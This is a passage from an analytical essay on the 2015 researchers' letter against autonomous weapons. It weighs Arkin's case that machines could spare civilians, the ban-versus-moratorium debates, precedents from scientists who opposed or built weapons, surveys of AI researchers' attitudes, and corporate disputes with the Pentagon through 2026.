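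The claim that drones are as cost-effective as nuclear weapons therefore fails under modestly more pessimistic assumptions about any of these numbers. Aguirre's broader point is stronger. Most governments could afford a swarm even at ten times his price, including many that could never build a nuclear weapon and so would not be choosing between the two. For a terrorist group, however, the case of Aum Shinrikyo suggests that the main difficulty would be competence rather than money.

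### What depends on autonomy

Much of what the letter predicted requires only cheap drones, which need not be autonomous. CTC Sentinel (2025), a counterterrorism journal, describes how consumer and racing drones, many of them flown by human pilots, became potent weapons in Ukraine. It predicts that their low price and easy availability will attract violent extremists.

| Use | Are cheap piloted drones enough? | What autonomy adds |
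|---|---|---|
| Arming rebels and terrorists | Yes | Less need for skilled pilots |
| Assassination | Yes | Resistance to jamming |
| Attack on a crowd with dozens of drones | Yes, with dozens of pilots | Fewer accomplices |
| Repression by a dictator | Partly, since pilots can refuse | Nobody left to refuse |
| Killing an ethnic group across a city | Only slowly or with many pilots | Selection on a large scale |
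| Killing 100,000 people one by one | No | The means of doing it at all |

The Kalashnikov comparison is therefore mostly an argument about cheap drones, and a ban on autonomous weapons would leave much of that problem in place. The claim about mass destruction does depend on autonomy, but it is more speculative because it requires software that works on a scale no one has demonstrated, as well as very large stocks of weapons. Even an attack on that scale might not be a global catastrophe.

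A drone that can finish an attack alone is much harder to jam, which gives armies a reason to adopt autonomy even if they have no interest in mass killing. An army could therefore end up with autonomous drones gradually, through software updates, and with enough of them it could have a weapon of mass destruction.

Mass killing would require large numbers of these weapons, which gives inspectors something to look for. Russell suggested on the podcast that a treaty could require a fixed ratio between weapons and human control stations. A country with a couple of hundred million armed drones and five control stations could not credibly say that a person would direct each attack. He also wanted manufacturers to check their customers and account for large orders, as chemical companies do under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A factory producing a million drones would be much harder to hide than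 a workshop producing twenty, which such controls would miss.

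## Whether autonomous weapons would spare civilians

The main moral objection to the letter was that a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. Soldiers kill civilians by mistake and sometimes on purpose, and machines might eventually do so less often. The best-known proponent of this view was Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech who had been in the debate for almost ten years when the letter came out.

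### Arkin's argument

Arkin did not think of himself as a supporter of autonomous weapons. In Communications of the ACM's *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*, where he answered Goose, he hoped that nobody would ever need them. But he considered the present level of civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable" and doubted that people would improve. His argument has four steps:

1. Soldiers regularly commit war crimes, and neither law nor training has stopped them.
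2. Many of these crimes come from fear, anger and a desire for revenge, which machines need not have.
3. Engineers could eventually build weapons that obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, at least in narrow situations.
4. Such weapons would save civilians, so there may be a moral duty to use them, and a ban would rule them out before anyone knew whether they worked.

The evidence for the claim about soldiers is good. In his 2013 essay *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin took his list of causes from a US Army handbook for military lawyers, articles in the Marine Corps Gazette and a book on the killing of civilians. The causes include heavy losses that make troops want revenge, insulting names for the enemy, inexperience, weak leadership and pleasure in killing. He also cited a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's mental health team on troops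 in Iraq. But he did not estimate in either of his 2015 articles what share of civilian deaths these causes explain. Removing them would not save civilians who die because the intelligence was wrong or because a commander judged their deaths proportionate.

The first advantage Arkin listed is that a robot does not have to protect itself. A soldier who cannot tell whether the figure in a doorway is armed may shoot first, because waiting could be fatal. A commander can let a robot wait and risk losing it if the figure is armed. Arkin also expected robots to have better sensors, to combine information faster, and to report abuses by the soldiers beside them. He thought they could avoid "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. He cited this tendency as a cause of the US Navy's downing of an Iranian airliner in 1988. Gubrud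 blamed the same disaster partly on the crew's reliance on automation. The two explanations are compatible, and together they suggest that safety depends on how people and machines share the work.

Some items on Arkin's list have little to do with a soldier's emotions. Unclear orders and pressure for a high body count come from superiors, and a robot would act on both unless its designers had enabled it to refuse. Arkin acknowledged that armed forces might not want robots with a right to refuse orders. Goose objected that a machine without anger also lacks compassion, which he called "a key check on the killing of other human beings". Arkin could answer that compassion has often failed, but he would still have to show that removing both emotions helps civilians overall, which probably depends on who gives the orders.

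Arkin had the least evidence for the claim that engineers could build such a weapon. His laboratory, with money from the US Army Research Office, had made a prototype and tested it in simulation. He called the work "baby-steps" and did not claim that an army could use it. He said many problems remained unsolved, including telling targets apart on the spot and recognising people who are out of the fight because they are wounded or surrendering. He hoped to rely on what he called bounded morality, in which a robot would need only the rules for one kind of mission, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, rather than a person's full moral faculties.

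Arkin also argued that AI researchers who thought the goal unattainable would effectively be saying that AI itself was unattainable. This does not follow, because a researcher can expect machines to match human judgement one day and still doubt that armies will wait until then, or pay for the restraint once it is possible. AI's progress since 2015 has strengthened Arkin's case that the goal is feasible, but it has not weakened the doubt about what armies will do.

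### What Arkin wanted instead of a ban

Arkin proposed a moratorium on developing and deploying autonomous weapons until governments had agreed on definitions and researchers had found out whether the humanitarian benefit was real. He would accept a ban if it was not. Otherwise, he thought armies should introduce the weapons gradually, alongside soldiers and with a human override. He wanted their use limited to high-intensity wars between states, because they would encounter more civilians in counterinsurgencies. He also suggested software that gives ethical advice to human soldiers.

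In 2015 Arkin's position was closer to the letter than the headlines implied, since he and the signatories both wanted to keep the weapons off the battlefield for the time being. But Arkin supported a moratorium, which would let the weapons in if they tested well, while the signatories wanted a ban, which would stay in force until governments changed the treaty. Goose acknowledged that nobody had proved a technical solution either possible or impossible, but he favored a ban because he thought the precautionary principle allowed states to act without waiting for certainty.

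The limits Arkin set also reduce the benefit he promised. Several of the causes of atrocity he identified are worst in insurgencies, where there is no clearly defined enemy, but he would have kept the robots out of those conflicts. Robots would be much safer to use in a tank battle between two armies in open country, but there would be fewer civilians to save.

Robotistry's *A Few Thoughts on “Killer Robots”*, a roboticist's blog post, questioned whether researchers needed to work on weapons to gain the knowledge that a ban would give up. They could study perception and ethical behaviour in robots that look after children, search for lost hikers or break up bar fights. This weakens the argument that a ban would stifle the research. The argument still has some force, because enemy fighters will try to look like civilians, whereas lost hikers want the robot to find them.

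### Ackerman and Kaplan

Evan Ackerman, the robotics editor of IEEE Spectrum, published the most widely discussed criticism in the week of the letter's launch. He had already made the same argument in 2012 in *Human Rights Watch is Apparently Terrified of Military Robots*, a reply to *Losing Humanity*. Noel Sharkey had said that no robot could tell a girl pointing an ice cream from someone pointing a rifle. Ackerman thought robots would soon do this better than people, even in the dark or in smoke, because they could combine ordinary cameras with infrared, radar and laser scanning. He also argued that a robot could hold its fire when unsure, and that once engineers had corrected a mistake in one robot, they could correct it in all of them.

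His 2015 article, quoted in Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat*, used this to challenge the signatories. He thought the question was whether armed robots could outperform armed humans and so reduce casualties on both sides. He also thought rules of engagement, the instructions that tell soldiers when they may fire, suited machines well, because a robot's sensors could establish whether a person has a weapon, has pointed it at the robot or has fired it, and whether the robot has been hit. He compared such robots to a self-driving car that is 5% safer than a human driver, which would still have accidents but would leave its passengers better off.

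Ackerman's questions identify threats to the robot, so they fit a sentry under attack much better than an offensive weapon looking for targets. Under the law of war, soldiers may attack enemy combatants who are threatening nobody at that moment, but not a farmer who carries a rifle to guard his animals. A weapon that fired only when shot at would be quite safe for civilians, but few armies would buy it for an offensive.

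Russell, Tegmark and Walsh defended a ban on autonomous weapons in a reply to Ackerman, also published in IEEE Spectrum. Arkin then joined the debate there with *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*. According to Georgia Tech's *Ron Arkin Discusses Why a Ban on Warfighting Robots is Premature* (2015), he linked to their reply as an example of a premature call for a ban. Much of the disagreement goes back to Ackerman's reading of the letter as assuming that robots are inherently more likely than people to cause unintended deaths. The letter does not claim this. It warns about intentional uses, such as assassination and ethnic killing, for which better target recognition would make the weapons more useful.

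Gizmodo's writer, who had signed the letter, thought Ackerman had overlooked the words "beyond meaningful human control". He imagined rival AI systems more intelligent than humans fighting each other too fast for anyone to follow. This was his own reading, as the letter leaves such systems out.

In *AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots*, Sean Welsh (2015) explained that he had not signed the letter partly because it did not address accidental deaths. He thought AI researchers were unusually well placed to determine whether a machine can distinguish targets or judge proportionality. He wanted them to read the Australian military's manual on the law of armed conflict, find out which of its duties a machine could perform, and let governments decide on the basis of experiments.

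Jerry Kaplan, who taught the ethics of AI at Stanford, made the argument in *Robot Weapons*, published in the New York Times on 17 August (Kaplan, 2015). He gave the example of a land mine, which explodes under anyone who steps on it, often long after a war. With a cheap camera and some software, the mine could spare children and animals, detect a uniform or a weapon, or respond only to military vehicles. It would then be the kind of offensive autonomous weapon that the letter proposed banning. Kaplan also worried that soldiers might die while waiting for a person to approve a shot. He cited the philosopher B. J. Strawser, who holds that leaders must protect those they send into a justified fight as far as they can. From this, Kaplan inferred a duty to use machines that are as effective as soldiers and fully controllable. He wanted international standards and testing instead of a ban.

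Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, called the mine example irresponsible. In *Ensuring Human Control Over Military Robotics*, Wallach (2015) pointed out that most mines lie underground, where dirt would cover the camera. He added that 161 countries had signed the treaty against antipersonnel mines, and that the prospect of a "smart" mine could undo this progress. The second point is stronger, because Kaplan compared his mine with an ordinary mine, while a country that has given up mines should compare it with having none.

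The choice of comparison matters for other weapons too. An article for the Council on Foreign Relations argued that autonomous systems able to fight at close range would need less high explosive and so would endanger fewer bystanders. That is probably true if such a robot replaces an artillery barrage, but if it attacks someone the army would otherwise have left alone, it causes an additional explosion, even if a smaller one.

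### Distinction, proportionality and the *Bulletin* debate

Goose objected to autonomous weapons for several reasons, including the loss of human dignity and accountability, but in answering Arkin he mainly questioned robots' judgement. In Communications of the ACM he asked whether a robot could work out what a person intends. He expected proportionality to be especially hard for a robot to judge, because a slight change in the facts can change the right decision.

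Human Rights Watch quoted a critic of its position who had no doubt that software could estimate the likely harm to civilians. Estimating the military advantage seems harder, because the value of destroying a bridge depends on where the commander plans to send troops tomorrow. The commander could enter a value before launch, but the weapon would then have to detect when events had made that value outdated.

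*Autonomous weapons, civilian safety, and regulation versus prohibition*, a debate among three writers in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2015 and 2016, considered where machines could make these judgements. Heather Roff, who wanted a ban as well as regulation, thought the technology of the time could recognise radar signals, heat, shapes and sensors sewn into uniforms. The sensors would help an army spare its own troops but not civilians. She quoted Russell's remark that "combatant" is "not a visual category"; a person without a uniform becomes a lawful target by what he does.

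Monika Chansoria, writing from India, replied that civilians were already dying for lack of better weapons. She cited a count of nearly 21,000 Indian civilians and security personnel killed in terrorist violence since 1988, and hoped that regulated autonomous weapons might one day help against groups that hide among the population. Her examples of lawful use, taken from Steven Groves of the Heritage Foundation, were tanks in a desert, warships far from shipping lanes, submarines, and aircraft in closed airspace. Weapons used in these settings could comply with the law because there is almost no civilian harm to weigh. The examples do not support her hope about terrorists, because fighting groups that hide among civilians puts those civilians at risk.

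Paulo Santos, the Brazilian participant, had signed the letter as a pacifist but now argued for regulation. He noted that face recognition might come to match pairs of faces better than people do. That would help a weapon find a man already on a list, but not identify which strangers in a crowd are fighting. Santos thought killing suspects this way would amount to assassination. He was also unimpressed by human control, which had not prevented the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki or an American gunship's attack on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Afghanistan on 3 October 2015.

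Roff's most useful contribution was to distinguish a weapon's precision from the choice of its target. A guided bomb is precise because it lands close to the spot a person picked. An autonomous weapon picks the target itself, so it can precisely hit the wrong one. She also extended the question to policing. Police may normally kill only to stop an imminent threat to life, but an armed aircraft that identifies a suspect can only fire or do nothing, because it cannot arrest him.

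### Measuring machines against people

If human soldiers make many mistakes, it is unreasonable to require a machine to make none. *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) turns Arkin's comparison into a legal test, under which an army may use an autonomous weapon in a combat situation only if the weapon can comply with humanitarian law at least as well as humans in that situation. The test does not depend on any forecast about AI. Under it, the same weapon could be legal at sea and illegal in a city, and its legality could change as the software improves.

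Human soldiers have a poor record of their own. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an article on human control and certification, describes how American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, during Operation Provide Comfort. It calls similar errors "all too common" and treats time pressure as one of the biggest causes. But applying the 2025 test would require reliable figures for people and machines in similar situations. Santos doubted that outsiders would even learn of civilians killed by autonomous weapons, given how secretive the United States had been about its drones.

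The error rate of an AI system that only advises people is not a measure of how often an autonomous weapon would attack civilians, because people may reject some of the system's recommendations. In a hypothetical example, a program recommends 100 targets, ten of whom are civilians. Officers remove six of the civilians and approve the rest, so civilians make up 10% of the recommendations but only about 4% of the approved targets (four of 94). An autonomous weapon that relied on the same program would attack all ten civilians. If the officers approved each name after only a glance, the result would be the same as with the autonomous weapon, but the letter's ban would not apply because a person formally made each choice.

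A program that searches intelligence files for members of an armed group has a much harder task than a missile that looks for warships in an empty stretch of sea. A high error rate in the program would be a reason to distrust software that identifies fighters, with or without a human reviewer, but it would be weak evidence about the missile's accuracy.

### Safer strikes and more of them

Russell came to think that how armies used autonomous weapons would matter more for civilians than how accurate the weapons were. In his essay for Issues in Science and Technology, he called the claim that they protect civilians, which American and British delegates regularly made in Geneva, perhaps the most serious argument in their favour. He thought that in 2015 machines probably could not recognise legitimate targets better than people could, but he noted that they had improved since. He objected that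 the claim depends on armies using autonomous weapons much as they use piloted drones. If more parties use them, more often, for different purposes or in more confusing places, civilian deaths could rise even if each strike is more accurate.

Autonomous weapons could kill fewer civilians per strike but more in total if they led to more strikes. Suppose an air force carries out 100 strikes a year, killing an average of two civilians in each, or 200 in total. It then switches to autonomous weapons, which kill an average of one civilian per strike. Because these weapons are cheap and put no pilots at risk, it now carries out 300 strikes a year and kills 300 civilians, 50% more than before.

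If the weapons cut deaths per strike by a fraction *r*, total deaths return to their original level once the number of strikes has grown by a factor of 1/(1 − *r*).

| Fall in civilian deaths per strike | Number of strikes at which the total is unchanged |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 times as many |
| 50% | 2 times as many |
| 80% | 5 times as many |
| 90% | 10 times as many |

If self-driving cars were 5% safer, as in Ackerman's example, about 5% more driving would cancel the benefit. With weapons as accurate as Arkin hoped for, armies could increase their strikes by much more than 5% before the benefit disappeared. Russell did not estimate how much more often armies would strike, so he showed that accuracy alone is not enough to spare civilians, but not that total civilian deaths would rise. Some of the additional strikes might replace shelling that would have killed more people.

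Autonomous weapons can also change the number of wars. Goose and Wallach both feared, as the Campaign had in 2013, that leaders would start wars more readily. Wallach added that a single accidental war would wipe out any benefit, though this depends on the size of the war. Some proponents hoped instead that robots would fight robots and spare everyone else. Walsh (2015) reported in *Why we should ban killer robots* that he was still hearing this argument in October. Russell replied that countries could then settle their wars by playing tiddlywinks, but he thought real wars end when one side can no longer bear the death and destruction.

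Arkin's best defence is that he never proposed unrestricted use. If armies used autonomous weapons only for a few kinds of mission, alongside soldiers, the number of strikes might stay near its current level, and greater accuracy would save lives. Whether armies would keep to those limits depends on governments, and cannot be determined by testing the robots.

Russell considered the emphasis on accuracy "misguided" on both sides. Campaigners who oppose autonomous weapons because they might shoot a child with a toy gun have to drop that objection once the software can recognise toys. Proponents who promise fewer accidents assume an army that wants to avoid them. If a swarm were sent to kill all the men in a city, better recognition would only help it kill more of them. Russell was more concerned with how the weapons would change warfare, the balance of power and people's right to personal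 security.

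## The comparison with chemists, biologists and physicists

In the letter's third paragraph, Russell and Tegmark compared AI researchers with the chemists and biologists who do not want to work on weapons, cited treaties that had "successfully prohibited" earlier weapons, and warned of a public backlash against AI. The claims about the treaties' history, researchers' attitudes and the danger to their reputation each need separate evidence.

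### Scientists who opposed weapons

The week after the launch, Asaro recalled in Scientific American that Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell had made their appeal ten years after the bombing of Hiroshima. Their manifesto, which Russell presented in London on 9 July 1955, had eleven signatories, ten of whom had won or would later win a Nobel Prize. The signatories warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. They did not think a ban would be enough, because they expected governments to build the bombs once a war began, whatever they had promised in peacetime. They asked governments to settle disputes peacefully instead. The manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists could talk privately, but the world's stock of nuclear warheads kept growing for another three decades.

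A closer precedent dates from September 1966, when 22 American scientists sent President Lyndon Johnson a petition that about 5,000 people later signed. They asked him to stop using chemical weapons against people and crops in Vietnam, and to declare that the United States would never be the first to use chemical or biological weapons. In Issues in Science and Technology, Stuart Russell summarised their case as a warning that biological weapons, once perfected, would become cheap and widespread weapons of mass extermination. He thought the American and British governments had accepted this argument before and might accept it again for autonomous weapons.

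Johnson's successor, Richard Nixon, renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, ordered the military to destroy its stocks and limited research to defence. Scientists had some influence on this decision, since Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped organise the petition, advised Nixon's staff. But officials had their own doubts about the weapons, which act slowly and depend on the weather, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Britain helped start the negotiations that produced the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972.

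In the 1980s many American scientists went further and refused to work on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Ronald Reagan's 1983 plan to shoot down Soviet missiles. The system would have relied on software to direct the defence within minutes. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on that software in 1985. He did not object to defence research, but he argued that the software could not be trusted because nobody could test it under realistic conditions before the war in which it had to work. Gubrud later made a similar point about rival networks of autonomous weapons.

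Thousands of academic scientists and engineers, including more than half the professors in the top twenty US physics departments, pledged to take no money from Reagan's missile-defence programme. Congress kept funding it, and other researchers took the money. The United States never built the shield Reagan had described, but technical difficulties and the end of the Cold War probably mattered more than the boycott.

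Russell and Tegmark also wrote that most physicists had supported the ban on blinding lasers, though they cited no poll. The main advocates of the 1995 protocol were the Swedish government, Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross, which had consulted eye doctors and laser specialists. According to Goose in Communications of the ACM, governments came to see that their armies would be better off if nobody had the weapons than if everybody did. Walsh pointed out in The Conversation that China and the United States had developed blinding lasers before the ban took effect, so the protocol stopped a weapon that already existed.

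### Scientists who built weapons

Ganascia and colleagues questioned the comparison with other scientists. They noted that French and German chemists had developed mustard gas, phosgene and other chemical weapons during the First World War. A student of the German chemist Fritz Haber devised Zyklon B as a pesticide, and the Nazis later used it in their gas chambers. Ganascia and colleagues attributed the bans to public horror at how armies had used such weapons, not to scientists. They also noted that many great physicists had worked in military nuclear laboratories.

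Haber is the best-known counterexample. He directed Germany's chlorine attack near Ypres in April 1915, and after the war he received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for synthesising ammonia. The American Chemical Society lobbied against the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, and the United States did not ratify it until 1975. Biologists also worked on weapons in the Soviet Union, which joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its germ weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people.

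None of this quite refutes the letter, because Russell and Tegmark wrote about chemists and biologists in the present tense and credited them with supporting the treaties, not with starting them. That description was accurate for American chemists by the 1990s, when their professional society and industry both backed the Chemical Weapons Convention. But chemists' reluctance seems to have followed the change in public opinion at least as much as it caused it, and governments that wanted such weapons found enough scientists to make them.

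"Successfully prohibited" is too strong for chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. International investigators later held its government responsible for further attacks, including a sarin attack that killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun in 2017. When the letter appeared, there had been reports of chlorine attacks in Syria for more than a year. Walsh was more careful in his reply to Galliott. He counted the bans on biological weapons, space-based nuclear weapons and blinding lasers as successes, but claimed only that stigma had limited the use of chemical weapons.

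Ganascia and colleagues also disputed the comparison with gunpowder and nuclear arms. Those inventions greatly increased firepower, but the group thought autonomy mainly increased the distance between soldiers and their targets, as the bow and the musket had. Their objection overlooks Russell's argument about scale.

### Why some bans held

In the more successful cases, the major powers gave up little that they wanted. Ground-based missiles could deliver nuclear warheads more cheaply than satellites. Armies can shoot enemy soldiers instead of blinding them. The 1995 protocol covers only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, so armies kept the ones they use to measure distances and guide bombs. Gas is of limited use against troops with masks and protective suits, and the Syrian government used it mostly on people who had neither.

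Autonomous weapons probably lack this advantage, as Trager pointed out. Russell's comparison with Nixon's decision is the best answer. A country with expensive aircraft and warships has much to lose if poorer enemies can buy cheap weapons of mass killing, so it may gain from a ban even if the weapons work well. This reasoning applies much better to small antipersonnel drones than to autonomous submarines, which few of those enemies could afford. Nixon's decision was also easier because he gave up a weapon his own officials rated poorly.

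The banned weapons were also easier to distinguish from permitted ones than autonomous weapons are. A bomb filled with anthrax has no civilian use, and a laser built to blind people differs from a laser rangefinder in purpose and usually in design, but an autonomous drone may be physically identical to a piloted one.

Public revulsion also helped, but the evidence that autonomous weapons provoke it is mixed. Goose expected a treaty to stigmatise autonomous weapons so strongly that even countries outside it would hold back. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) cites a 2020–2021 survey in which about 61% of adults across 28 countries opposed fully autonomous weapons, with majority support only in India. But *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, notes that earlier research found that such opposition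 varied between people and depended on circumstances.

Gas and blinding lasers also cause distinctive injuries that people can easily imagine and fear, but an autonomous drone kills in the same way as a piloted one. The objection is to how the weapon selects its target, which a photograph of the victim cannot show. A preemptive ban requires campaigners to create a stigma before the weapons have caused a well-known atrocity, and this may therefore be harder for autonomous weapons.

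Scientists' support helped in some of these cases but did not decide the outcome. It mattered most for biological weapons, whose value officials already doubted, and least for nuclear weapons, which governments thought they needed despite the physicists' famous warnings.

### What researchers told surveys

The signatures on the letter could not establish what most AI researchers wanted, but three later surveys give better evidence. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020), whose title quotes respondents, asked AI professionals at American companies about working for the Pentagon. The research organisation RAND surveyed software engineers about particular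 military uses, and CSET later compared RAND's results with those of Aiken and colleagues.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 524 machine-learning researchers, September–October 2019 | 17% | 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on autonomous weapons |
| Aiken and colleagues | 160 AI professionals in the US, March–May 2020 | 4% | 38% felt positive about Pentagon-funded AI projects, and under a quarter felt negative |
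| RAND, as reported by CSET | 1,178 software engineers, December 2020–April 2021 | 1.1% | 71% were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised |

The survey by Zhang and colleagues is the best test of the letter's claim. It also covered forecasts of AI progress and researchers' immigration plans, so people's views on weapons were less likely to affect whether they answered. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities and had fewer citations, so the results may not represent senior people in industry.

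The respondents distinguished sharply between kinds of military work. Only 20% strongly opposed research on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and only 6% strongly opposed research on military logistics. If their own organisation decided to work on autonomous weapons, 31% of all respondents said they would resign or threaten to. This group made up 42% of those who opposed such work, which implies that roughly three in four respondents opposed it at least somewhat. Three-quarters of the opponents said they would avoid working on the project.

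This supports the letter's claim about autonomous weapons, at least for people who publish research. But Russell and Tegmark wrote "AI weapons", a much wider category, and researchers object less to military work in general. In the survey by Aiken and colleagues, nearly 40% felt neutral about Pentagon projects, and just over half had worked for an employer with Pentagon contracts. The battlefield project they asked about involved augmented-reality headsets for soldiers, so the answers are weak evidence of attitudes to weapons that choose targets. In RAND's survey, most engineers were comfortable with a wide variety of military uses. At least a third of those surveyed at three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley*. Both surveys had such low response rates that their exact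 percentages are not very reliable.

Autonomous weapons could still be built even if a large majority of researchers opposed them. If the respondents to Zhang and colleagues' survey were typical of the 3,030 researchers contacted, about a quarter, or nearly 800 people, would not object to the work, and a weapons programme could run with far fewer.

Researchers can also contribute to weapons without meaning to. In *The implicated scientist*, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) argue that AI has depended on military money since the 1960s, and that calling a project "basic research" lets scientists overlook what the funder wants from it. Some of the Pentagon's calls for basic research have listed training students for the defence workforce as a criterion. The potential value of the department's AI-related spending rose from $269 million in 2022 to more than $4.3 billion in 2023, when it made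 up 95% of the federal total.

Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia also give the example of Helsing, a German company that makes AI-enabled drones. Its chief scientist used to help run Facebook's AI research, and its staff have published at major AI conferences. A researcher who publishes a better method for recognising objects in video cannot control whether a drone company uses it, whereas a chemist who does not want to make nerve gas can avoid doing so fairly reliably.

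### What companies and their employees did

Researchers had a chance to act on their views in 2018. Google had an 18-month contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to develop software that detects and classifies objects in drone footage. As Aiken and colleagues recount, thousands of employees signed a letter telling the chief executive that Google "should not be in the business of war", and several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, 59% of researchers supported the withdrawal and 9% opposed it.

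The protesters objected to more than the 2015 letter did, because Maven's software helped human analysts and did not attack anything itself. They were also unusually successful. When Microsoft employees objected that year to a bid for the Pentagon's cloud-computing contract, the company kept its bid and won the contract. The Pentagon got the technology it wanted in both cases, since other contractors continued the work on Maven.

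On 4 February 2025 Google removed its promise about weapons from its AI principles. Hassabis, who had signed the 2015 letter, was one of two executives who announced the new principles. They wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead its development. The signatories had committed only to calling for a ban, and Google did not announce that it would build autonomous weapons, so Hassabis did not break a promise. But the signatories had expected the belief that one's own side must stay ahead to drive an arms race. According to Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, technology companies used to keep their military work as quiet as possible and now advertise it.

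Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a more public dispute with the Pentagon in 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that he believed in the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies. He was proud that Anthropic had been the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. But he refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use and threatened to end Anthropic's contract.

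Amodei's reasons differed from the letter's. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current AI systems were not reliable enough to run them, and he offered to help the Pentagon improve their reliability. His position is closer to Arkin's moratorium than to a ban. More reliable models would remove his stated objection to such weapons but add to the signatories' fear of cheap weapons in the wrong hands.

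The Pentagon responded to the refusal by labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts on 25 September. The court found "ample support" for the label, with one judge dissenting, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation.

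Anthropic then asked the full appeals court to reconsider. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises the company's argument that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case.

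Employees of rival companies supported Anthropic. By 27 February, more than 200 people at Google and OpenAI had signed an open letter calling for the same limits, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Fortune (2026) put the number at nearly 900 by 10 March. The Decoder reported that more than 100 of Google's AI staff also wrote to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean.

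OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company shared Anthropic's limits. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) described a plan to keep OpenAI's models in the cloud instead of installing them in equipment such as autonomous weapons. The company then reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the deal, partly because of "lethal autonomy without human authorization".

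The few people who resigned are a far smaller share than the 31% who had told Zhang and colleagues that they would leave or threaten to. The comparison is rough, because neither Google nor OpenAI had announced that it was building an autonomous weapon, and threats to resign may go unreported. Even so, it is easier to say in a survey that you would resign than to give up what may be a very well-paid job. Researchers' opposition seems real, but so far it has mainly put pressure on managers, who can resist it when a government or a competitor pushes harder the other way.

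### Why researchers feared a backlash

Russell had raised the question of reputation before the letter. According to Goose, Russell told the Geneva meeting in April 2015 that the prospect of autonomous weapons was already damaging the AI community's reputation.

The worry was that a few groups might build weapons that killed people in some shocking way. The public might then distrust AI in general, and governments might cut research budgets or restrict useful applications, such as medical diagnosis or safer cars. AI researchers had reason to be nervous, because their field had lost much of its funding in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, when results fell short of what researchers had promised, and it had only recently become successful again.

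This fear also explains why the signatories wanted a treaty and not just a professional code. A researcher who turns down weapons work keeps a clear conscience but does not protect the field, because the public may blame AI for what somebody else builds. The person who accepts the work keeps the salary but shares the damage to AI's reputation with everyone else in the field. Solving that problem requires a rule that binds the people willing to do the work.

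The sciences in the letter's comparison provide little support for its prediction that autonomous weapons could cause a public backlash against AI. Haber received his Nobel Prize within a few years of the gas attack at Ypres, though some scientists in the Allied countries protested. Physicists became more prestigious after Hiroshima, and governments gave them far more money than before the war. Nuclear power is a better precedent, since many people associated it with the bomb, but the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl also did much to turn the public against it. People can also oppose a weapon without rejecting the science behind it. Most people oppose nerve gas, for example, but don't reject chemistry.

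Military work could harm AI research even if the public never objected. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* warns that growing military budgets may draw more researchers and institutions into weapons projects. It recommends that universities treat military funding as cautiously as many already treat industry funding, but does not ask them to refuse it.

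By warning the world about killer robots, AI researchers risked strengthening the association with weapons that they wanted to avoid, and some of the press coverage did strengthen it. Their best protection was to make clear that the people who understood the technology opposed the weapons, which may be why Russell and Tegmark devoted a quarter of a very short letter to what scientists want.

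## The researchers and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

AI researchers could speak for their profession, but few had worked on a treaty. Russell was an exception, and mentioned in Issues in Science and Technology that he had spent more than a decade on verification for the nuclear test ban treaty. Several members of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had already helped win treaties. The Campaign argued mainly that machines should not decide to kill people, while the researchers argued mainly that autonomous weapons would make every country less safe.

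### Dignity, accountability and public conscience

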